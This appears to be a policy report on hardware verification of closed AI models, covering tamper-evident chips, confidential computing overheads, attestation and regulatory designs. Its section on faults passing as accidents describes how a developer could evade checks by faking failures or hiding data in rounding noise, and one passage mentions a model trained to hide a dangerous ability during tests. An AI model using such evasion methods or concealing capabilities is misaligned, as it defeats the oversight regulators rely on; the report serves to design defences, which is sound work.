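O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. A tamper-evident device can be opened, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has done so. Some devices also respond to tampering, for example by erasing their keys.

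Nobody knows how to make a large AI chip tamper-proof against a state. Ansari instead recommends making chips tamper-evident, so that if a government attacks its own chips, inspectors can later find traces of the attack. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, also suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

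Inspections have to be fairly frequent, though. If an inspector finds a broken seal in June and last saw it intact in January, five months of attestations are in doubt. The developer could not have changed records undetected after sending their hashes to an outside party, but the inspector could not be sure the records were true when the machine signed them.

O'Gara and colleagues describe several enclosures that could detect an intrusion. One has a fine electrical mesh in its walls, and another fills its interior with radio waves and senses changes in their reflections. A third derives its encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure alters those variations, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. This protects the data even when the power is off, whereas a sensor would need a battery.

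Engineers have used tamper-detecting enclosures mostly on small, cool devices, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need strong cooling. Technicians also have to replace broken parts. False alarms would be common in a large data centre even with very reliable enclosures. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, 10,000 of them would produce nearly three a day. Each false alarm would lead to an inspection if the device only recorded it, or stop a server if the device erased its keys.

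### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

Tamper evidence works by deterrence, so it depends on what the attacker stands to lose. O'Gara and colleagues sort attackers using three categories from CNAS. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. Covert attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid getting caught, and open attackers do not care whether they are caught.

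*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses a related idea from cryptography, the covert adversary, who exploits any gap but complies when false claims are likely to be detected. A developer that wants to keep selling its model fits this description. It needs customers and regulators to keep believing its reports, so a successful attack gains it little once they find out.

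A covert attacker also has to be lucky every time. Suppose that tampering with one server carries a 5% risk of discovery, and that the risks are independent. The chance of discovery for a company that tampers with 50 servers is

$$1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

If one extracted key worked for all 50 servers, the risk would stay at 5%, which is another reason to register a separate key for each machine.

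Tamper evidence does not deter anyone who gains enough from a single success. A thief who has copied a model's weights still has them after the inspector finds the broken seal. A state that is about to leave a treaty may not mind being caught either. Tamper evidence is therefore better at deterring false claims by a developer than at keeping its weights secret. A locked model on a customer's premises needs hardware that erases its keys before the customer can reach them.

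### Faults that can pass for accidents

Deterrence also requires the verifier to distinguish cheating from accidental failures. A developer that cannot produce a record may plausibly blame a server crash. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the rate of accidental failures from Meta's training of Llama 3, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Chips can also miscalculate without crashing. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), the number of defective data-centre chips that escape factory testing is at least ten times the industry's target.

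This gives a dishonest owner an excuse, because the owner can make the hardware appear to fail at any time. If the owner faked ten failures a day among 96 real ones, nobody would notice on any single day, since the daily number normally varies by about ten. Over 30 days, the verifier would expect about 2,880 failures, give or take 54, but would see about 3,180, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

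The calculation works only if the verifier knows the rate of genuine failures. Meta's figure comes from one training run on one type of chip, and a company that faked failures from the beginning would make its own high rate look normal. A regulator could compare the company's rate with other operators' rates and ask to test the broken parts. It could also set a limit in advance and count every missing record above that limit as a failed check, whatever the explanation. This would penalize some honest companies for bad luck, so the penalty for a small excess should be mild.

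*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* notes that a cheat can blame a wrong output on ordinary computational noise, such as rounding differences, and that statistical tests can limit but not eliminate the information hidden in this noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still be hidden. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days.

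The best response is to remove the rounding noise. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software that makes a large model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If the same calculation always gave the same result on working chips, a developer could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. It could still blame a defective chip, but the auditor could test that claim by rerunning the request on the same chip.

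### Strengthening the weak links

Guarding the site is the most direct defence against physical attacks. If a neutral company houses the developer's machines, the developer no longer has custody of the hardware being checked. Leading developers are unlikely to move all their computers, but they could put the key broker and a few machines for tests and recomputation in a locked room that the regulator also guards. The rest of the data centre would still need inspections.

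Using chips from several vendors gives less protection than it appears to. The 2025 attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA's attestation depended on those processors. An auditor should check whether the products share a weakness before counting them as independent evidence.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes open designs for guarantee processors, but these help only if someone can show that the finished chip matches the published design. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from a cryptocurrency research group, argues that a supply chain outsiders can check is within reach. Ilhan and colleagues propose concentrating on the most critical chips and having neutral third parties check them. That seems more practical than examining every processor in a data centre, and a small security chip is much easier to inspect than a GPU.

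Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design or program follows its specification. It could remove many of the bugs that AI models now find quickly, and at the AViD workshop Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper proofs could play a major role in this. O'Gara and colleagues think that proving everything about every component is unrealistic, but that proofs are worthwhile for the most critical ones. A proof covers only the attacks in its specification, so if the specification assumes that nobody can read the memory from outside, the proof gives no protection against someone who can.

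Key revocation works only if someone reports or discovers the theft, and a developer that has extracted a key from its own server will not report it. According to the forum post on TEEs, Intel also cannot repair the hardware weakness behind the 2025 attack with a firmware update. Revoking the keys of every affected processor would stop the attack but also disable honest owners' attestations. Intel places such attacks outside its scope, so its trust rating gives no assurance against them. A regulator would need its own rule, such as accepting reports only from machines in sealed enclosures that an inspector has recently examined.

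### Authentic evidence about an unsafe model

Some failures can occur even when the hardware is secure. A developer might test a model, learn that it helps people design pathogens, and serve it anyway. Every attestation would be authentic, and the hash would correctly identify the dangerous weights. An evaluator might also miss a dangerous ability, or the developer might train the model to hide it during tests. In either case, the weights being served would still match the ones the evaluator approved.

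The two kinds of failure require different responses. If someone has stolen a signing key, the regulator has to doubt earlier reports and replace the key or the machine. If the evaluation was wrong, the earlier reports become more useful, because they show which servers ran the unsafe model and when. New hardware would not make that model safer, so the developer would have to withdraw it or add better safeguards, and evaluators would have to improve the test it passed.

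## Costs, engineering obstacles and commercial incentives

A developer that moves its models into TEEs needs more chips to answer the same number of requests. In published tests, machines lost from about 1% to about half of their output, depending on the software and workload.

### Traffic between the CPU and the GPU

In Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200 chips, the slowdown from turning on the chips' protections depended heavily on the workload. The protections made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary serving and 33.4% slower when it ran with vllm-lens, the tool for reading a model's internals.

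McCann-Sayles and Verma trace the difference to the link between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU sends the GPU hundreds of instructions to generate each token. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read the CPU's protected memory directly, so everything that passes between them is encrypted and goes through a shared staging area. The arithmetic inside the GPU still runs at almost full speed.

Serving software normally avoids most of this traffic by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it with one instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies out the activations with small pieces of Python code that run between operations. A replay would skip that code, so the software has to send every instruction separately. Sending them separately without vllm-lens added 33.1% overhead, so the tool's own code adds little.

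Evaluators would wait much longer even without a TEE, though. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary serving, 1.567 seconds with the tool but no TEE, and 2.168 seconds with both. They suggest recording every layer except the ones under study, which should make the tool faster with or without a TEE.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of a single instruction. On one B200, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, confidential mode added about 12 microseconds. If the CPU sends $n$ instructions per step and each takes $c$ longer, the delay per step is

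$$t_{\text{extra}} = n \times c$$

vLLM, a popular serving program, sent about 185 instructions per step for a small model, which gives about 2.2 milliseconds. The step had taken 4.5 milliseconds without protection, and output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Since one step produces a token for every request in the batch, a busy server spreads the same delay over more work.

### Measurements on newer chips

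An early study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. Later tests have found a much wider range of slowdowns.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Results for the faster B300 appear in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

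| Test | Model and chips | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Ordinary serving | 6.7% slower |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, one H100 | Ten requests a second | 15% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 30B, one H100 | Five requests a second | 17% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Adapted software, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less output |
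| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 397B, B300s | Adapted software, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1% to 7.5% less output |
| Yin and Wang | Gemma 4 26B, B300 | Standard software | 28% less output |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | Standard software, 32 long requests at once | 30% less output |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | Standard software, one short request | 48% less output |

Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the protected machine's output. The table uses the unprotected machine's output as the base, as in the other tests.

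Most of these testers have a commercial interest in the technology. Verma works for Tinfoil, Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, all of which offer confidential computing, and NVIDIA makes the chips. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, have less at stake. The testers with a commercial interest have still published some unfavorable figures, and they agree on the cause.

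Software explains most of the spread. In confidential mode, the program that schedules the work has to wait each time the GPU returns a token. Adapted programs move that wait to a separate worker so the scheduler can continue. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost output on one model just by changing a setting. Developers with their own serving code would have to make such changes themselves.

The slowdown is also greater for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt. Asad and Grunseid found that MiniMax-M2.7's throughput fell by about 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. Training slows down more than well-adapted serving. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% for training in their recommended setup, and Verma and Drean measured 18% to 32%.

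Faster chips can lose a larger percentage of their performance to the protected link. When Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell chips, the slower one lost about 10% and the B300 lost 26%, because the B300 calculates faster but its protected link is no faster.

If protection reduces a machine's output by a fraction $s$, a developer needs $1/(1-s)$ times as many machines to do the same work. A fleet of 200,000 chips would need about 6,000 more at a loss of 3%, but about 86,000 more at a loss of 30%. At that scale, months of work adapting the software to reduce the loss would cost far less than the chips it saved. A developer could also protect only some of its machines, but its attestations would then cover only the requests those machines handled.

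### Models that need more than one server

NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight connected GPUs. Yin and Wang's B300s had about 287 gigabytes of memory each, so eight of them have about 2.3 terabytes. That memory has to hold users' conversations as well as the model's weights, so a developer would have to split a model with several terabytes of weights across multiple servers.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go from one GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. They measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the protected link between a CPU and a GPU. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between two GPUs in the same protected server. Neither team measured a model running across servers, but a route with about a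 fiftieth of that capacity would probably slow it badly.

A planned standard called TEE-I/O would let GPUs and network cards encrypt this traffic in hardware and join the protected area directly. That should remove much of the slowdown within a server and allow direct transfers between servers. The tested machines did not yet have TEE-I/O, which the processors, devices, drivers and operating system must all support.

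Protection of the links between GPUs inside one server also differs between chip generations. Verma and Drean report that Hopper chips isolate the whole group of GPUs instead of encrypting the links between them. Pour Demain's eight H200s belong to that generation, so the test kept the cloud company's software out but would not have stopped someone who could tap the wiring. Blackwell chips encrypt these links. They also leave the switch that connects the GPUs outside the protected area, which is safer but prevents the switch from adding up the GPUs' partial results.

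On a Blackwell server, a program called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs are connected, and it runs on the owner's side of the machine. Yin and Wang found that a customer can use attestation to verify the GPUs but not this program or the routing tables it sets. If the developer owns the server, a regulator would have to take the developer's word for both.

### What each company's chips attest

Chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon each support a different kind of claim.

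- NVIDIA's GPUs sign their own reports with a key burned in at the factory. According to NVIDIA, a verifier normally checks them once, at start-up.
- Google's TPUs support attestation within Google. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened TPU platform that has protections "comparable to a typical TEE". Google's Titan security chip anchors the attestation, and Google's own services check it. The company publishes hashes of the programs, but in November 2025 it still only planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.
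- Amazon attests the software on a rented virtual server. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* says that a customer can prove to anyone that only trusted software, drivers and start-up programs are running, provided the customer has built the system image for this purpose. *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, a summary of a 2025 Amazon talk, says that the feature extends to servers with GPUs and other AI accelerators. The evidence comes from Amazon's Nitro security system, so it says less about the accelerator than a report signed by the accelerator would.

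A developer that used all three kinds of chip could use only its NVIDIA machines for customers who want attestation, but then it could not move their requests to idle TPUs when those machines were busy. Recomputing a sample of answers would avoid much of this problem, because the auditor checks the output instead of relying on each chip's signature. The auditor would still have to measure normal rounding differences for every kind of chip.

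### Frequent releases and limited debugging

A developer that updated its serving software twice a week on three kinds of chip would produce over 300 new measurements a year. Updates to drivers, firmware and operating systems would add more. Each update also takes time to spread through a fleet, so verifiers would have to accept both the old and new versions during the rollout, then stop accepting the old one.

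Google publishes the hash of each program before the program handles any traffic. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system with a similar verifiable log, which adds less than 10% to the GPU's processing time for each request. Such logs let a developer release a version immediately and still leave a record of it.

Protected machines are also harder to repair. Engineers usually find out why a server is slow by timing each operation on the GPU, but these timings could reveal secrets, so NVIDIA disables the usual timing and profiling tools in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debugging mode to see where time was being spent. Leftovers from earlier tests could also distort their results, and one early run showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that really lost 2%. Google is stricter and gives nobody a command line on its protected machines, even in an emergency.

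Engineers normally investigate a fault by rerunning the failing request on an unprotected machine. In a TEE that protects users' data, they cannot read that request. The developer would have to ask customers to volunteer examples or write synthetic ones, which might not cause the same fault. Faults that appear only under heavy traffic or in long conversations could take much longer to find.

### The budget for a retrofit

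MIRI has a design for monitoring a data centre from outside its chips. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $1 billion of AI hardware, that means less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. Cankaya thinks paying far more would be sensible to avoid a catastrophe, but expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it is cheap.

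The system has no price yet to compare with the target. Its share of total costs should fall in larger data centres, because the three racks for recomputation need not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Each new building would add costs for network taps and guards. TEEs have no separate retrofit cost when the chips already include them, but if they reduced output by 3%, a developer would have to buy about 3% more hardware to compensate. A 30% loss would require 43% more hardware, well over Cankaya's limit.

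### Developers

Developers have selfish reasons to pay some of these costs. TEEs make it harder for an outsider or a disloyal employee to copy the weights, and inference verification can detect tampering with a deployed model.

Verification could also bring in customers who will not send their data to a developer's servers. NVIDIA observes that companies that must keep data on their own premises are often limited to open models or ones they build themselves. Pogorelec reports that customers are asking AI laboratories to let leading models run on infrastructure the customers control. The Weight Custody Manifest is meant to let developers lock their weights to approved machines, which could allow them to serve more of these customers.

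Developers have less incentive to provide proof to a regulator. An auditor's code review could delay releases, and a competitor without that obligation could ship sooner. Even a log of hashes discloses information such as how often the developer changes its software. Counts of requests could reveal how fast the business is growing and how many customers have exemptions from its filters.

Signed records could also increase a developer's legal exposure. Suppose someone uses a model to plan an attack while its filter is off. Without reliable records, the victims' lawyers might struggle to prove that the filter was off, but a signed log would show when it was off, to the minute. The same log would help a developer that had kept the filter on. Developers that are confident in their operations should therefore worry less about signed records, although few large companies can be sure that nothing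 will go wrong.

### Cloud companies and their customers

Cloud companies sell confidential computing because some customers will not use a cloud without it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces new confidential services from Google Cloud and includes a testimonial from an executive at Symphony, a company that serves banks. The executive says that moving such customers to the cloud would otherwise have been impossible. Google chose the testimonials, so they are weak evidence of how many customers feel this way. Apple's decision to run part of its Private Cloud Compute service on Google's protected machines is better evidence, because Apple is relying on those machines to keep its own privacy promises.

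Google also now lets customers of one service use Intel to check its attestations. The company evidently thinks some buyers care who does the checking. Amazon is pursuing customers who want the hardware nearby, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon's AI Factories put NVIDIA and Trainium chips inside customers' own data centres.

Encryption makes it harder for a cloud company to inspect its customers' programs, and NVIDIA notes that the company cannot be sure those programs are harmless. Reporting customers' computing use to a regulator would be worse for business, because customers might move to a rival that reported less. The company would gain little from reporting unless the law required it of every provider.

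Customers want their data to stay private and want to receive the model they paid for. They have less reason to pay for proof that the developer ran a filter on their own employees' requests, and no reason if they plan to misuse the model. They also gain little from knowing how the developer treats other customers' requests or what it runs internally.

### NVIDIA's objections and the Chip Security Act

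Confidential computing helps NVIDIA sell chips to hospitals, banks and governments, and the company works with outside programmers to make model-serving software run faster in confidential mode. But it objects to controls that a chip's owner cannot refuse. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in kill switch or backdoor would create a weakness that hackers could exploit and damage trust in American technology. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, including tools that monitor a chip's health.

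The security argument against a universal off-switch is strong, because an attacker who learned to trigger it could disable hospitals and laboratories along with the intended target. The argument is weaker against attestation that only reports what a chip has loaded, which NVIDIA already sells. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that the American government can track or disable.

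The American bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the draft as requiring a way to track where chips are, such as building inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

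Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that they could do it, but had never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but it suggests that NVIDIA's resistance may have more to do with sales than with engineering.

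The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. By 9 December all three were in the House's final text. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass the defence bill within days. One of the other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. NVIDIA, with the White House's support, had helped to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill, but lawmakers turned against the company after questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

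The Chip Security Act would do little directly to verify closed models, because a chip in the right location can still run a model without its filters. The law could help indirectly if chipmakers responded by giving every chip a reliable identity, which inspectors could use to check a developer's inventory. If companies met the requirement mainly with written statements, the law would add almost nothing to what a regulator could already request.

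### Whether the market will supply verification

IFP argues that companies will not build these capabilities without help, or will build them too late for the data centres now under construction. It acknowledges that developers, data-centre owners and customers all want some form of proof. But no single company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and private firms tend to invest too little in public safety. IFP therefore proposes a public research programme of about $30 million over three years, after which industry would take over. The designer of flexHEG, the scheme the programme would develop, wrote IFP's essay, so he has an interest in its conclusion. The amount is small, though, compared with the cost of training a single large model.

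The products on sale support part of this argument. Without being required to by law, companies have built features their buyers will pay for, such as private conversations, encrypted weights and proof that a server runs approved software. Competition has also pushed them to reduce the slowdown.

The same products leave gaps where buyers have little to gain from closing them. NVIDIA's design still requires trust in the company that supplies the software, Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and Google has used its attestation internally before opening the evidence to outsiders. None of these products shows that a developer has logged every request or that the developer has no other servers.

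Competition may not close those gaps. Suppose a complete log of filter decisions costs a developer $10 million a year, brings in $2 million of extra sales and prevents $50 million of harm to people who are not its customers. The log is worth building, but the developer would lose $8 million a year on it, and rivals that left it out could charge less. Customer demand for privacy can still make the log cheaper, because privacy features use much of the same hardware and software. If the features that customers already buy covered $9 million of the cost, the log would add only $1 million, and the developer would build it for the extra sales alone.

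Commercial incentives work best for evidence about individual answers, where a customer and a regulator want nearly the same thing. They work much less well for chip inventories, training records and evidence about models that only the developer's staff use, since no customer is buying these. A developer that volunteered such evidence would bear the delay and legal risk alone, so most developers will probably wait for a rule that binds their competitors too.

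## How a combined regime could be structured

A rule binding every large developer would have to assign responsibilities. The developer can read suspicious conversations, question its staff and close accounts, so it should keep detecting and investigating misuse. Hardware can show outsiders that the agreed processes ran. An independent auditor can judge whether those processes are adequate, which requires reading secret code and testing filters with attacks the developer has never seen. A public authority would set the duties and act when a developer fails to meet them.

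The auditor and the authority should be separate, because developers would probably show less to an auditor who could order them to withdraw a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's AI law into practice, describes a similar division of work, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four ways to check a developer: audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware, and whistleblowers. Different claims about a closed model need different combinations of these methods.

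| Claim | Evidence | Who sees it | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service runs the model that evaluators tested | Signed answers or a recomputed sample, compared with the hash of the tested weights | Customers see the hashes, the auditor sees the sample results | The weights |
| The filter runs on all requests except those from exempt accounts | Receipts and numbered logs | Customers see their own receipts, the public sees totals | Conversations and the names of exempt customers |
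| The filter works well enough | Tests with unpublished attacks | The auditor and the authority see the results, the public sees a summary | The attacks and the filter's code |
| The developer acts on misuse | Investigation files and records of closed accounts | The auditor reads a sample | Customers' identities and investigators' methods |
| Internal models follow the stated rules | Internal logs, checked against hashes from network taps | The auditor, on the developer's premises | Research and unreleased models |
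| There are no hidden machines | Chip inventories, invoices and inspections | The authority | The developer's exact capacity |

Hardware verification is most useful for checking claims about the model and the filter's coverage, and least useful for checking whether the filter works and whether the developer acts on misuse.

### Three possible designs

Under voluntary attestation, the developer decides what to prove. It publishes the measurements of its serving software, and its customers' programs check them. This requires no law, so a developer could start now, but it could also stop just before making an embarrassing change.

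Under audited attestation, an independent body keeps a register of measurements. The developer registers each version of its model, filter and settings before using it, and its servers send the body their latest log numbers and settings hashes every minute. An auditor confidentially reads the code from which the hashes were computed and labels each version approved, pending or withdrawn. The body never holds the keys to the weights, so it cannot leak the model or shut it down, and customers keep their service if the body's computers fail.

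Under mandatory gating, chips do not run a model without a certificate from the authority, much as the essay on GPU certificates proposed for open models. Ansari describes how a small co-processor could enforce this by holding a licence that the authority must keep renewing. The chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out. In one version, thousands of tiny security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for defences against side-channel attacks. A scheme that RAND describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

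The table gives one workable version of each design.

| | Voluntary attestation | Audited attestation | Mandatory gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | The developer holds them all, apart from those inside the chips | The developer holds the keys to the weights, the independent body holds the key that signs the register | The authority, or several bodies together, holds the key that signs licences |
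| Updates | The developer publishes new measurements when it likes | The developer registers a version and runs it while the auditor tests it, for up to two weeks | A new version waits for its certificate |
| Emergencies | The developer acts alone | The developer registers a fix, uses it immediately and explains it within a day | The authority issues a provisional certificate |
| Research exemptions | The developer decides and need not disclose them | The developer registers each exempt project with an end date, and the public sees how many there are | The authority licenses laboratories or exempts small machines |
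| Faults | The developer explains them | Missing records above an agreed rate count as a failed check | A chip with a faulty licence circuit stops until someone repairs or replaces it |
| Appeals | Customers complain to the developer | A second auditor, then the authority, then a court | A fast court hearing, because the model is already off |

Gating, like the off-switch on a leased model, requires a decision about how long each permission should last, but the decision affects a whole country. With 30-day licences, a dangerous model could run for weeks after the authority stopped renewals. One-day licences would shorten that period, but a long breakdown at the authority's signing service could then stop every licensed chip. Sharing the key among several governments adds the risk that one of them does not respond. Ansari found no prototype of such a scheme and no settled answer to what should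 happen in that case.

A chip would also have trouble distinguishing a model from other programs, because a GPU multiplies numbers whether it is running a model or a weather simulation. The authority could require a certificate for every program, which would burden every university laboratory, or only for very large jobs, which a developer could split up to avoid the requirement. Ansari cites research showing that models far below the usual computing thresholds can still be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

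Gating can prevent a violation, whereas attestation only reveals one. Prevention matters most against a company that ignores fines and court orders. A regulator can order an ordinary domestic developer to stop, so audited attestation seems the best of the three designs for now. It could expose an unregistered change within minutes, and it gives nobody the power to turn off other people's computers. Its weakness is the auditor's workload, since the developer may register new versions faster than anyone can read them. A voluntary trial with one developer would show how serious that problem is.

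### Fitting the designs to current law

None of the main AI laws requires hardware evidence, but some leave room for it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline for incident reports as 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent.

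New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped earlier provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection. The Act also creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might specify what evidence developers should keep. Governor Kathy Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The switch would not have to involve chips, since a developer can turn off its own service with software.

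Illinois's SB 315 is the best starting point for a combined regime. It is the only one of the three state laws to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Receipts and signed logs could provide part of the evidence for that.

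The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the information reviewed. An auditor could therefore ask for signed records if the developer has them, although the Act does not clearly oblige a developer to create them. The developer may require the auditor to read everything on its premises and may forbid copies. If it let the auditor keep hashes of the documents, the auditor could confirm a year later that nobody had altered them.

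The Act also gives voluntary promises some legal force, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promised that a registered filter runs on all traffic outside a listed set of accounts, the developer could be fined up to $1 million the first time it broke that promise and up to $3 million after that. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large under the law, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent. The developer could weaken the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, imposes the same duty to follow the framework and the same 30-day rule.

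The EU AI Act's computing threshold still relies on figures that developers report themselves. A proof of how much computing a training run used would suit this rule well once such proofs work at full scale, but it would not make the threshold a good measure of danger. Ansari points out that developers can improve an existing model with a little fine-tuning, or let it compute for longer when it answers, without training a new model above the threshold. New York and Illinois count fine-tuning towards their threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but not the computing a model uses to answer.

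The American federal government has a framework for testing advanced models before release, but the public knows little about it. According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), it was unclear in July 2026 how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether federal testers would accept hardware evidence, though a hash of the tested weights would be an obvious request. A voluntary programme would probably not replace the Illinois audits, because the state accepts a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as strict.

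Several states could share one register and one set of audit results, so developers would not have to prove the same thing repeatedly. The states may be able to share confidential material safely without building a new system. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they exchange safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

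### Evaluators, inspectors and whistleblowers

People can do some of this work without special hardware. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

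An embedded evaluator can ask why an engineer changed a filter, or notice a risk that nobody thought to log, but may also come to depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes several safeguards for independent evaluators in general. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and could publish criticism without disclosing confidential details. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It could also make evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer. Waiting periods matter because the field is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

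With numbered logs and random samples, a few evaluators could check claims about all of a service's traffic. No team could read all of it, because a large service might handle 100 million conversations in a day, and one person reading 200 a day would need about 1,370 years to get through them.

Inspectors can count chips and look for broken seals, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no technical obstacle to regular data-centre inspections. But inspections take a lot of labour, and the regulator still depends on the machines' records between visits.

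Whistleblowers can reveal what dishonest managers leave out of company records. The Illinois General Assembly's Act protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the Act, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a technician who noticed unregistered servers might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Anthropic's framework would protect employees and contractors more broadly, which makes sense when outside firms run some of the tests.

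These measures are ready sooner than most of the hardware, so a regulator should start with them. Hardware evidence would then help evaluators and inspectors decide where to look, and could corroborate a whistleblower's claim against the company.

### Power, privacy and competition

The main objection to mandatory gating is that it concentrates power over computing. Whoever signs the licences could stop a company, a university or a newspaper from using AI. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse even a chip registry. Supporters of gating reply that several bodies could share the signing key, so that none could act alone. This protects against one rogue official but not against a government that controls all the keyholders.

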